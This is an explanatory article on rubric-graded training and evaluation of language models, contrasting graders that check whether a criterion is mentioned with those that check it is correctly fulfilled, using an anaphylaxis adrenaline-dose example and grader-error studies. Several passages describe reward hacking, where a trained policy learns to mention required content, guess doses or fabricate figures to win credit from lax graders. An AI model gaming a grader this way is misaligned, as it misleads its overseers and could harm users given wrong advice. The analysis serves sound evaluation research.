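# Checking That a Rubric Criterion Is Mentioned Versus Checking That It Is Correctly Fulfilled

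## What is the difference between mentioning a criterion and fulfilling it?

A rubric is a list of requirements, called criteria, for judging a piece of work. Schools and examination boards have long used rubrics so that different markers award points for the same things. Researchers who build language models now also use them to judge answers that have no single correct form, such as medical advice or a legal memo. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering one dimension of quality. Each criterion usually has a weight for its importance. A second language model, the grader, which many papers call a "judge" or a "verifier", reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion "met" or "not met".

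Rubrics have two main uses. In evaluation, the verdicts add up to a score that researchers use to compare models. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, does this with criteria written by physicians. In training, a model learns from the same score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) lists a use in between, in which developers rank candidate answers by rubric score and keep the best ones as training data.

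*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical medical rubric for the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each have a weight of 5. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has a weight of 4, showing the arithmetic and using the patient's data have 3 each, and remarking on what the deficit indicates has 2. The last criterion, with a weight of −1, penalises an answer that omits the risks of overcorrection.

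With the negative criterion left aside, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met:

R = (sum of w_k g_k) / (sum of w_k)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the grader marks criterion k as met and 0 if not. The positive weights in the bicarbonate rubric sum to 22, so an answer that gets everything right except the dose scores 17/22, or about 0.77. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues used simpler weights, from 1.0 for an essential criterion down to 0.3 for an optional one. To handle negative weights, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the answer with the weight's absolute value when the undesirable feature is absent, and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

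When R is used as a training signal, it is called the rubric reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. Most of this literature uses a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues) and the grader scores each one. To compare the answers, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage (*SVoT*, 2026). Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If all the answers earn the same reward, the policy has nothing to learn from them, and *StructReward* (2026) drops such groups from the update.

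All of this depends on g_k, which records the grader's verdict on the answer, and that verdict may not match what the answer does.

### Five answers and four checks

For example, a rubric might include the criterion "states the correct adult dose of intramuscular adrenaline for anaphylaxis". Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway or collapse the circulation, and the first treatment is adrenaline (epinephrine) injected into the thigh muscle. Resuscitation Council UK's *Emergency treatment of anaphylaxis* (2021) sets the adult dose at 500 micrograms, which is 0.5 mL of a 1 mg/mL solution. *Special circumstances Guidelines* (Deakin, Benson Clarke and colleagues, 2025) gives the same dose. "Correct" here means that the answer agrees with the guideline. The 2021 guideline describes the scientific evidence for its recommended doses as weak and says they are based on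 what is safe and practical to inject in an emergency. The criterion is still usable as long as everyone knows which standard applies.

Now suppose that a user asks how to treat an adult with anaphylaxis, and that five answers come back:

- The first does not mention adrenaline at all.
- The second recommends intramuscular adrenaline at once, with no dose.
- The third recommends 5 mg of intramuscular adrenaline, ten times too much.
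- The fourth recommends 500 micrograms.
- The fifth recommends 500 micrograms in its second paragraph and 5 mg in its closing summary.

The tenfold error is plausible because hospitals stock adrenaline both as 1 mg in 1 mL, for injection into muscle, and as 1 mg in 10 mL, usually for cardiac arrest. Five millilitres contain 500 micrograms of adrenaline in the weaker solution and 5 mg in the stronger one. Resuscitation Council UK advises keeping the two in separate packs to prevent such errors.

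Only the fourth answer fulfils the criterion, if fulfilment means doing what the criterion requires, completely and correctly. Whether the other four receive credit depends on what the grader checks. It may look for any mention of adrenaline, for some dose, for the right dose, or for the right dose with nothing in the answer that contradicts it. The same criterion and the same one-word verdict can reflect any of these four checks.

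A rubric with three criteria from the 2021 guideline shows the effect on the reward. The dose criterion has a weight of 5, "says to call for help early" has a weight of 3, and "says that the patient must not stand or walk" has a weight of 2. If all five answers fulfil the last two criteria, each answer has 5 of the 10 available points, and the dose criterion determines the rest.

| Answer | Topic | Some dose | Right dose | Right dose, no contradiction |
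|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adrenaline | fail, 0.5 | fail, 0.5 | fail, 0.5 | fail, 0.5 |
| Adrenaline, no dose | pass, 1.0 | fail, 0.5 | fail, 0.5 | fail, 0.5 |
| 5 mg | pass, 1.0 | pass, 1.0 | fail, 0.5 | fail, 0.5 |
| 500 micrograms | pass, 1.0 | pass, 1.0 | pass, 1.0 | pass, 1.0 |
| 500 micrograms, later 5 mg | pass, 1.0 | pass, 1.0 | pass, 1.0 | fail, 0.5 |

The correct answer earns full marks in every column, so a developer who tested the grader only on correct answers would see no difference between the four checks.

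The difference is large in training. If the five answers form one GRPO group and the grader checks only for the topic, the mean reward is 0.9. The answer that omits adrenaline gets an advantage of −2 and the other four get +0.5 each, so the update reinforces the overdose as much as the correct dose. The policy learns to mention adrenaline but not how much to give.

The check for some dose is stricter but in one respect worse, because a policy that does not know the dose does better by guessing than by leaving the number out. The three answers with a number now get about +0.8, and the two without one get about −1.2. The update therefore makes the 5 mg answer more likely and the plain recommendation of adrenaline less likely, although everything in that recommendation is true.

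A check for the right dose lowers the 5 mg answer to about −0.8 but still raises the contradictory answer along with the correct one. Only the last check raises the correct answer alone, giving it +2 and each of the others −0.5.

Even with a perfect grader, the 5 mg answer earns 0.5 in the right-hand column, the same as the answer that never mentions adrenaline, although the 5 mg answer could kill a patient who follows it and the other only fails to help. Verdicts of "met" and "not met" can't record this difference, but three-state scoring can, because it marks each criterion as correct, missing or wrong. Adding up the points also hides which criteria an answer met. An answer with the right dose but nothing about calling for help or lying still would also earn 0.5. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise the general objection to summed rewards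 that different patterns of verdicts can produce the same number.

### Two failures that look alike

A grader that credits the second answer and a grader that credits the third both accept a mention as fulfilment, but the two mistakes need different explanations and probably different fixes.

The second answer doesn't give the dose that the criterion requires. A careful reader who had never heard of adrenaline could notice this by searching the text for a quantity. If the grader marks the criterion as met, it has read the answer loosely or filled in what the writer presumably knew.

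The third answer gives a drug, a route and a dose in the form the criterion requires, but the dose is wrong. Nothing in the sentence "give 5 mg intramuscularly" shows the error, so the grader has to compare the dose with the correct one, 500 micrograms. That figure can come from the wording of the criterion, from a reference answer (one accepted as correct and shown to the grader for comparison), or from the grader model's own knowledge. The criterion as worded above does not include it.

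The difference becomes clear if the grader must quote the passage on which it bases its verdict. This rule would probably work for the second answer, which has no dose to quote, but for the third the grader would quote "5 mg" and accept the answer.

Some false claims are also much harder to catch than a tenfold overdose. Suppose an answer gives the adult dose as 300 micrograms. The same guideline gives that dose for children aged 6 to 12, and Resuscitation Council UK's *Guidance* on anaphylaxis notes that most auto-injectors prescribed for adults also deliver 300 micrograms. A grader with a rough idea of the subject would find the number familiar, even though it is not the recommended adult dose.

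The literature does not always distinguish an answer that never makes the required claim from one that makes it wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues' "topical alignment" category covers both failures. It describes a grader that checks only for broad relevance to the topic instead of verifying "exact factual accuracy or the precise characterization required". Combining the two does little harm when counting errors, but it matters when deciding how to fix them, because better reading addresses the first failure and only access to the right answer addresses the second. The grading instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) do separate them. One line requires the grader to distinguish superficial mention from partial, adequate and stronger treatment, and another warns it not to assume that plausible-sounding factual claims are correct.

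The fifth answer fits neither description because it states the correct dose but also contradicts it in a false summary. Read literally, "states the correct dose" is satisfied, and the false summary could fall under a separate, absence-based criterion, which rewards an answer for avoiding something, such as wrong doses. That approach is coherent, but it only works if somebody writes the second criterion. Under the three criteria used here, the contradiction would not be penalized. A reader in an emergency could not tell which of the two doses to inject, which is a good reason to count the answer as a failure.

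Grading instructions can settle part of this in advance. The German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), written for scoring students' responses, specifies that negated or explicitly rejected content does not count as mentioned, and that in doubtful cases a yes-or-no criterion gets a "no". An answer with the sentence "500 micrograms would be wrong" would earn nothing for the number. The fifth answer is less clear-cut because it gives a second dose without withdrawing the first.

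For some criteria, mentioning and fulfilling are the same. One example that Mahmoud and colleagues collect is "The response discusses treatment options for X", which an answer fulfils by discussing them. The two differ when a criterion requires a particular assertion, such as the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and differ further when it requires that an answer contain no medically incorrect statements. The first two criteria are both presence-based, meaning that they reward an answer for containing something, so a grader cannot tell from that label alone how much to check.

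### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a criterion the grader marks as met when the answer does not fulfil it. In the adrenaline example, the topic check produces three: the answer with no dose, the 5 mg answer and the contradictory answer. The check for some dose produces two, the check for the right dose produces one, and the strictest check produces none.

A false negative is the reverse error, in which the grader marks a criterion as not met although the answer fulfils it. None of the four checks produces false negatives, because each is at most as demanding as the criterion. They occur when a grader looks for specific wording. "Inject 0.5 mL of 1 mg/mL adrenaline into the outer thigh" states the correct dose, but a grader searching for "500 micrograms" may reject it. Making a grader stricter therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a grader that is strict about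 wording can reject correct answers.

The effect of both errors on the reward follows from the formula. Let f_k be 1 if the answer really fulfils criterion k and 0 if it does not. The difference between the reward that the answer receives and the reward that it deserves is

(sum of w_k (g_k − f_k)) / (sum of w_k)

Each false positive adds the weight of its criterion to the numerator, and each false negative subtracts it. For the 5 mg answer, the topic check produces an error of 5/10, half the scale. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a grader may get roughly the right total while being wrong about several criteria.

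Nobody can look up f_k, so researchers substitute the judgement of human experts or of a reference panel of stronger graders, and count an error wherever the grader under test disagrees with it. A "false positive" in a published table is therefore a disagreement with that substitute. The false-positive rate also depends on the denominator. In the tables of Mahmoud and colleagues, agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100%, so their false-positive rate is a share of all verdicts. Statisticians usually divide by the number of unfulfilled criteria alone, which gives a higher figure. If 60 of a grader's 100 verdicts are on unfulfilled criteria, and it wrongly credits 12 of those 60, its false-positive rate is 12% by the first method and 20% by the second.

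## Why do graders accept a mention as fulfilment?

Some grading instructions require only that the content appear in the answer, so a grader that follows them exactly will pass the 5 mg answer. Other instructions require the content to be complete and explicit, but graders still pass answers that don't meet that requirement. Published prompts and the errors researchers have collected show both problems.

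### From criterion to verdict

Under the grading prompt in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), a grader should judge each criterion separately. The grader reads the criterion to determine exactly what it requires, looks for specific evidence in the answer, decides yes or no, and cites the evidence or explains what is missing.

A grader can make an error at each step when applying the criterion "states the correct adult dose of intramuscular adrenaline for anaphylaxis". It may take the criterion to be about adrenaline treatment in general. It may accept a sentence that only comes close to stating the dose. It may also find the right sentence but pass an incorrect dose of 5 mg, because the criterion doesn't include the correct figure and the procedure doesn't require the grader to look it up.

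The order of the output also matters. Language models write one word after another, so an explanation can influence a verdict only if it comes first. Mahmoud and colleagues used a template that puts the explanation before the verdict, and the prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) forbids even a provisional verdict before the analysis. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt for research reports that requires the reply to begin with "yes" or "no" and give the justification afterwards. Yazdani and colleagues ask for a single word, PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT, with no explanation. The order probably matters less for models that reason at length before they reply, as 17 of the 18 graders tested by Peng and colleagues did.

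### What the prompts ask for

Several research groups grade with a template in the style of HealthBench. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues gave to all their graders, an answer must meet every part of a criterion to pass. But if the criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer does not need every item that follows. In the template's example, the criterion is about practical ways to save electricity at home, such as lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, and an answer that mentions only LED bulbs passes.

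The exception is sensible for lists of examples, but "including" can also introduce a required part. For the criterion "describes the first treatment for anaphylaxis, including the correct dose of adrenaline", a grader that applied the exception literally could treat the dose as optional and pass the answer that leaves it out.

The template has no instruction to check whether the content is true. It comes closest in an example about undesirable features, where the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information" and the answer correctly attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis. The grader has to judge truth there because the criterion is about accuracy, but it wouldn't have to for a criterion that asks for ways to save electricity. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), another study of training with graders, reuses the rule for undesirable features in a template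 file named after HealthBench.

Mahmoud and colleagues included an instruction to look for falsehoods in their prompt for rubric-free judging, in which a different judge rates whole answers without seeing the rubric, but not in the prompt that produces the training reward. The rubric-free prompt asks the judge to count false claims, fabricated references and medically incorrect statements, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short one that is fully accurate.

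The research-report prompt of Peng and colleagues follows the grading code of an earlier benchmark, ResearcherBench. The grader should reply "yes" if the answer "clearly includes or adequately expresses the main content of the criterion". Other lines require a "no" for partial coverage and special attention to numbers and specific claims. The grader still has to decide what the main content is, and could reasonably choose "use adrenaline" and treat the dose as a detail. According to the prompt, the verdicts will be used to calculate recall, the share of the required content that an answer covers. Recall does not fall when an answer adds something false.

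*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark built from online consultations, gives the plainest instruction to check for presence. A positive criterion is true "if the model includes the required information". For negative criteria, the grader should "simply detect presence" and leave the minus sign to the scoring formula. The grader must also quote the sentence that supports its verdict, which reveals when a dose is missing but not when it is wrong.

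With the negative criteria in LiveMedBench, a grader can catch a false claim just by checking whether the answer makes it. One criterion penalises answers that incorrectly suggest antibiotics for a viral infection. The rubric writer has already decided that antibiotics would be wrong, so the grader only needs to find the suggestion. But a criterion that penalised "recommends 5 mg of adrenaline" would miss an answer that recommends another wrong dose, such as 3 mg.

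Other prompts tie fulfilment to the wording of the criterion. In the legal benchmark *LexRubric* (2026), a criterion is met if the answer matches its description. The prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) defines a presence-based criterion as met when the content "appears explicitly", and it classes "correctly states that X" as presence-based. This is reasonable when the criterion spells out X, because an answer that states X is then correct on that point. It doesn't work for "states the correct dose", because the criterion doesn't say what the correct dose is. The German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* combines mention and fulfilment in one expression, "genannt/erfüllt" ("mentioned/fulfilled").

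Criteria can themselves confuse mention with fulfilment. *RuACT* (2026), a study of criteria that stop providing a training signal, reproduces a medical rubric with a criterion headed "Mentions Urea Cycle Disorder". The criterion's text requires the answer to identify the patient's disease as a urea cycle disorder, specifically ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency. An answer that listed urea cycle disorders among several possibilities would satisfy the heading but not the text. Shan and Shao see a general weakness in criteria, which typically define what to evaluate but not how to evaluate it.

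Several prompts are strict about completeness. *Not All Criteria Matter* tells the grader to count partial satisfaction as failure and to judge meaning instead of overlapping keywords. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* rules out credit for "almost" satisfying a criterion, forbids the grader to infer what the writer intended, and requires a "no" when in doubt. These rules should stop a grader from passing the answer with no dose, but they do little to stop it from passing the 5 mg answer, which is explicit and complete.

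*RubricArmor* forbids the grader from replacing the criterion with an independent solution, which rules out one way of catching answers that mention a criterion without correctly fulfilling it. The rule presumably protects correct answers that differ from what the grader would have written.

Only a few of these prompts ask the grader to check whether claims are true. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, tells the grader to be "strict about factual accuracy but flexible about wording". *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* includes the warning about plausible-sounding claims. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the grader can return "contradicts" for a substantive factual error, as a separate verdict from "missing", but an error here means a conflict with the criterion. None of these instructions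 gives the grader knowledge that it lacks.

*Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, addresses the problem when the criteria are written. Its prompt has the rubric writer ask whether an answer could satisfy a proposed criterion and still be wrong about the central question. If so, the writer should drop the criterion or limit its weight. According to the prompt, a model can also fabricate names, numbers and quotations when the grader only checks "is it present".

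### 53,447 wrongly credited criteria

Better wording only helps if graders follow it. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this using errors from four training runs, two in medicine and two in science. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular points in training, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same template. The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader had credited a criterion that all three panel models rejected.

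To classify these disagreements, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training grader's explanation for marking it "met" and the panel's three explanations for marking it "not met". GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence on what the training grader had failed to enforce, without naming any medical or scientific content. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types, each with two sub-types, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned every case to a sub-type.

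The third column of the table below paraphrases the paper's example for each sub-type. Those examples are abstract because of the ban on naming content, so the last column adds invented ones about anaphylaxis. The shares for incomplete enumeration and concept substitution are each the parent type's share minus the published sub-type's share.

| Type and sub-type | Share | What the grader accepted | Invented example |
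|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial compound** | **36.0%** | | |
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | A statement of the outcome, without the required distinction between two categories | Criterion: recommends adrenaline and gives the dose. Answer: recommends adrenaline |
| Incomplete enumeration | 3.1% | Several relevant examples, where the criterion required at least three, each explained | Criterion: explains three warning signs. Answer: lists three signs |
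| **Implicit-as-explicit** | **34.6%** | | |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | Something a reader could infer, as if the answer had stated it | Criterion: says to call an ambulance. Answer: says the patient will need hospital care |
| Missing supporting element | 16.6% | A recommendation without the required explanation of why it was necessary | Criterion: explains why the patient must not stand. Answer: says only that the patient must not stand |
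| **Imprecise verification** | **29.4%** | | |
| Concept substitution | 8.3% | A related concept in place of the required one | Criterion: recommends intramuscular adrenaline. Answer: recommends intravenous adrenaline |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | Content on the right topic, without the specific claim | Criterion: states the correct dose. Answer: discusses how doctors choose a dose |

In the partial compound and implicit-as-explicit categories, which make up 70.6% of the cases, the answer lacks something the criterion requires. Wrong content can be common only in the remaining 29.4%, where the topical alignment category also includes content that is merely vague. Most of the collected errors are therefore omissions, like the answer that recommends adrenaline without a dose.

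The template explicitly requires the grader to return true only if the answer meets every part of a compound criterion, yet more than a third of the errors broke this rule by accepting answers that met only some parts. The exception for "such as" and "including" may explain some of these errors, but the published shares don't show how many.

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the patterns reflect fundamental limits of rubric checking rather than the blind spots of a particular model. That may be right, but the graders also shared a template and similar rubrics. If a rubric has many two-part criteria, any careless grader will make many missing-conjunct errors. The stable mix could therefore be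 due as much to the criteria as to the graders.

A more important limit of the evidence is that the method is much better at finding missing content than false content, which partly explains the small share of wrong content in the table. A case counts only if all three panel models reject the criterion. Suppose an answer wrongly gives the adult dose as 300 micrograms, and the training grader accepts it. If even one panel model also accepts it, the collection records no error. The panel worked from the same template as the grader, with no instruction to check truth and no reference answer.

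Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth. They tested it against human experts, counting a criterion as "not met" only when the whole panel rejected it. The panel's macro-F1 was 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. Macro-F1 averages a grader's performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, and 100 means perfect agreement. The answers in this test came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo and were graded with different rubrics from the 53,447 cases, so the scores reflect the panel's general competence more than its accuracy on those cases.

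The classification also depends on language models. GPT-5.4 diagnosed the errors from what the graders had written about the answers, without seeing the answers themselves, and it was a member of the panel whose verdict it was explaining. The shares are best read as a rough guide to where graders make mistakes.

### Errors in both directions

Peng and colleagues used human labels instead of a panel. They tested graders on two kinds of long material. In deep research, a model gathers information and writes a report, which here averages about 7,100 tokens (word pieces). In agentic coding, a model uses tools to work on a software project, and the grader reads the record of the whole session, which averages 49,400 tokens. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 report criteria and 843 coding criteria, each paired with a fixed report or session.

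Two groups of people independently labelled every item in RuVerBench and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers rechecked each disagreement against the evidence. Under their guidelines, an output that discusses a related topic but omits a required number, qualifier or conclusion does not fulfil the criterion. Labellers had to decide from the supplied material alone, and the researchers had removed criteria that depended on missing outside information. RuVerBench therefore mainly tests reading, and a high score does not show that a grader can recognise a false claim about the world.

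The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fulfilled criteria that the grader accepts and the share of unfulfilled criteria that it rejects. A grader that accepts everything therefore scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding sessions, at 89.4%. The two groups of people averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best graders were about as reliable as a person working alone. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the training runs above, scored 88.9% on reports and 77.1% on coding.

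The researchers found two main kinds of error among the leading models. In partial satisfaction, the grader treats a fragment of evidence as fulfilment. This happened even though the researchers had excluded criteria that combine several independent conditions, so compound criteria can't be the whole explanation. In requirement expansion, the grader requires something that isn't in the criterion.

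In one example of partial satisfaction, a report criterion required a table row about a particular study to include the study's title, an F-test (a statistical test) and industry diversification. The row gave relevant information about the right study (the market, the period and the main conclusion) but lacked the required fields. Qwen3.5-27B still marked the criterion as met.

In one case of requirement expansion, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer describing GitHub filters for matches to public code because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure. The criterion did not require that phrase, and the human label was "satisfied". A grader can also replace the criterion with its own norm. One coding criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a session in English because English matched the language of the user's request.

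A model's strictness can vary by task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions, where it often turned optional conditions into requirements, but permissive on reports, where it accepted partial reasoning and near-matches. The leading models also tended to fail on different items. The error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. This low overlap is compatible with the stable mix that Mahmoud and colleagues found, since two graders can make the same kinds of mistake on different criteria. It also suggests that their unanimous-rejection rule discards many real errors, because one lenient panel model is enough to remove a case.

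Graders also make mistakes that long material does not explain. *RubricEval* (2026), which tested graders on instruction following, found that most did poorly on several kinds of criteria, including topic scope, format structure and task completion. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about order or sequence, even though a reader can check these from the text alone.

A stricter prompt can correct a grader that accepts partial fulfilment, but it can also make another grader reject good answers. Peng and colleagues tested a prompt that accepts only explicit and complete fulfilment, using six graders and a fifth of the benchmark. On coding sessions, it raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. On reports, it lowered the scores of four of the six graders. The size of these changes is uncertain because a fifth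 of the coding items contains only about 29 unfulfilled criteria.

Asking about several criteria in one call had a clearer effect on coding sessions, where every tested grader lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On reports, the changes were small and mixed. Evidence in a coding session may be spread over many tool calls, failed attempts and repairs, and the grader has to search all of it for each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' template also puts all the criteria into one call. But on their shorter medical answers, grading each criterion separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points, so batching probably explains few of the errors in their collection.

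Repeating the question helps only with errors that come and go. If a grader has probability p of reaching the right verdict in one call, the majority of three independent calls is right with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If a grader returns a given verdict with probability 0.9 on each independent call, a majority of three calls returns it with probability 0.972. If the probability is 0.1, the majority returns it with probability 0.028. Voting therefore strengthens whichever verdict the grader already favours. In the tests of Peng and colleagues, three to five votes gave most of the available improvement. But on 19.8% of the coding criteria, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of its nine runs, and a single call on these criteria was right only 10.5% of the time, so the grader was repeating the same misreadings on almost every run.

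## When does the criterion contain the right answer, and when must the grader know it?

For a question about adrenaline, the criterion "states the correct dose" leaves the grader to find the dose. A rubric writer could avoid this by putting the dose in the criterion, but not every requirement can be written that way.

### Three ways to write a criterion

A criterion can also test a mechanism instead of a number, such as why haemoglobin concentration falls in pregnancy. Blood consists mainly of red cells and plasma, its liquid part. Both increase in pregnancy, but plasma increases more, so the blood becomes more dilute. A rubric writer could test an answer on this in three ways.

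| Criterion | What the grader has to do | Source of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | Compare the answer with the criterion | The criterion itself |
| Correctly explains why haemoglobin concentration falls | Find the explanation and decide whether it is right | A reference answer or the grader's own knowledge |
| Contains no medically incorrect statements | Find every medical claim and check each one | The grader's own knowledge or an outside source |

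Suppose an answer attributes the fall to the body making fewer red cells. Under the first criterion, the grader only has to notice that the required statement is missing. Under the second, the answer gives an explanation of the right form, so the grader has to know that it is false. Under the third, the grader would have to catch the same mistake even if it appeared in passing in an answer about something else.

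Comparing texts takes some knowledge too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave their graders the example of a question whose answer is vitamin K. "Phylloquinone" counts as correct because it is the chemical name of vitamin K, while "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general. A grader that didn't know the chemical name would reject a correct answer. But this is knowledge of vocabulary, which language models have plenty of, and the grader doesn't need to know what vitamin K does.

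The third kind of criterion is much harder to grade because one verdict depends on many judgements. Say that a grader wrongly objects to a true claim with probability a and catches a false claim with probability d. If its judgements are independent, it passes an answer with n true claims and no errors with probability

(1 − a)^n

and an answer in which one of the n claims is false with probability

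(1 − d)(1 − a)^(n − 1)

For 40 claims, with a = 0.01 and d = 0.8, the grader judges 99% of true claims correctly but passes only about 67% of flawless answers. It also passes about 14% of flawed ones. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and a grader that gives a single verdict on a long answer may not check the claims one by one. *Eat Your Precision* avoids the single verdict by splitting the answer into units of about a sentence and judging the truth of each.

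### When the criterion states the fact

Graders do very well when they have the right answer and only need to compare the response with it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how well models express uncertainty, gave its grader the correct answer to short factual questions. A human annotator who labelled a sample under the same guidelines agreed with the grader on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question.

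In the few cases where graders err, they tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader compared GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes with the official answers. It passed about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong (0.9% of all cases) and rejected about 15% of those that people considered right (10.8% of all cases). Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

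*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found the same imbalance in 624 answers, with 5 errors that were too lenient and 66 too strict. Most of the strict errors occurred where the list of accepted answers was incomplete. An answer that matches the reference is therefore very likely to be right, but one that doesn't match may be wrong or just missing from the list.

These were mostly short answers to a single question. In a long answer, the grader first has to find the relevant passage, and it may accept a passage that meets only half of the criterion, as in many of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues collected. Three other things can go wrong even if the grader finds the passage and reads it correctly.

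An answer can give the right dose and contradict it elsewhere, as when the text recommends 500 micrograms of adrenaline and the summary recommends 5 mg. The prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* requires that nothing in the answer contradict the main point. The prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) is less clear. Under its rules, the grader marks an answer correct if any part of it agrees with the right answer, and incorrect only if it agrees with a known wrong answer or directly contradicts the right one. The adrenaline answer therefore qualifies as both correct and incorrect. Another rule makes a pass more likely, because it counts a wordy answer as correct if it eventually gives the correct information. Two people applied the same rules to 235 answers, and one agreed with the grader on 90.2% of them and the other on 86.0%.

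The answer may also add a false claim that doesn't contradict the criterion. "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, so anaemia in pregnancy never needs treatment" fulfils the first criterion in the table, and a grader is right to mark it as met. The rubric is at fault because it has no criterion for the second half of the sentence. For questions with several correct answers, *Why Don't You Know?* uses a stricter rule that marks the whole answer incorrect if any item is outside the correct set. That works when someone can list the full set, which is rarely possible for everything a medical answer might include.

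Finally, the criterion may be wrong. If a rubric writer types "5 mg" instead of "500 micrograms", a grader who only compares texts will reward the overdose and penalize the correct dose. Such errors are not rare in unchecked material. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

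### What real rubrics contain

To find out what rubrics reward, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the grader must check. The criteria came from RubricHub, the collection of machine-written rubrics they used to train their policies. They then did the same with HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The table gives each category's share of the total weight.

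| Category | Typical criterion | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options for a condition | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Enumeration | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% |
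| Style | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1.1% and 1.4% fit neither group. Specific assertions are the largest category in both collections. This helps graders, because a criterion of this kind usually contains the fact that the answer should state.

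The classification has no category for criteria that name a subject and require the answer to discuss it correctly, so their share is unknown. Some are probably among the enumerations. To grade "Lists at least three symptoms", for example, the grader has to know whether the items listed are symptoms of the disease, as well as count them. Others may be among the specific assertions, because the categories overlap. The HealthBench criterion that illustrates enumeration, for instance, requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions, which is an assertion. The 49.4% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often a RubricHub criterion contains the right answer.

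Absence-based criteria differ in the same way. One HealthBench criterion penalises an answer that places a hormonal contraceptive under a non-hormonal heading. The criterion identifies the mistake, but the grader has to know which contraceptives contain hormones. The criterion "Contains no medically incorrect statements" requires the grader to identify the mistake as well.

The small weight given to verified correctness limits how much even a perfect grader can penalize false statements. Under a rubric with RubricHub's average mix of criteria, an answer that meets every criterion except the one against incorrect statements still earns 96.4% of the reward, and it loses the same amount for one false statement as for ten. This imbalance matters in training, where the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained learned to meet many more presence-based criteria but slightly fewer absence-based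 ones.

The researchers think the imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting that an answer should contain, but can't list all the ways it might be misleading, padded, overconfident or subtly false. In the adrenaline example, there is one right dose and countless wrong ones, and the writer usually has to choose the criteria before seeing the answers. A general ban on wrong doses would cover them all, but the grader would then have to recognise them.

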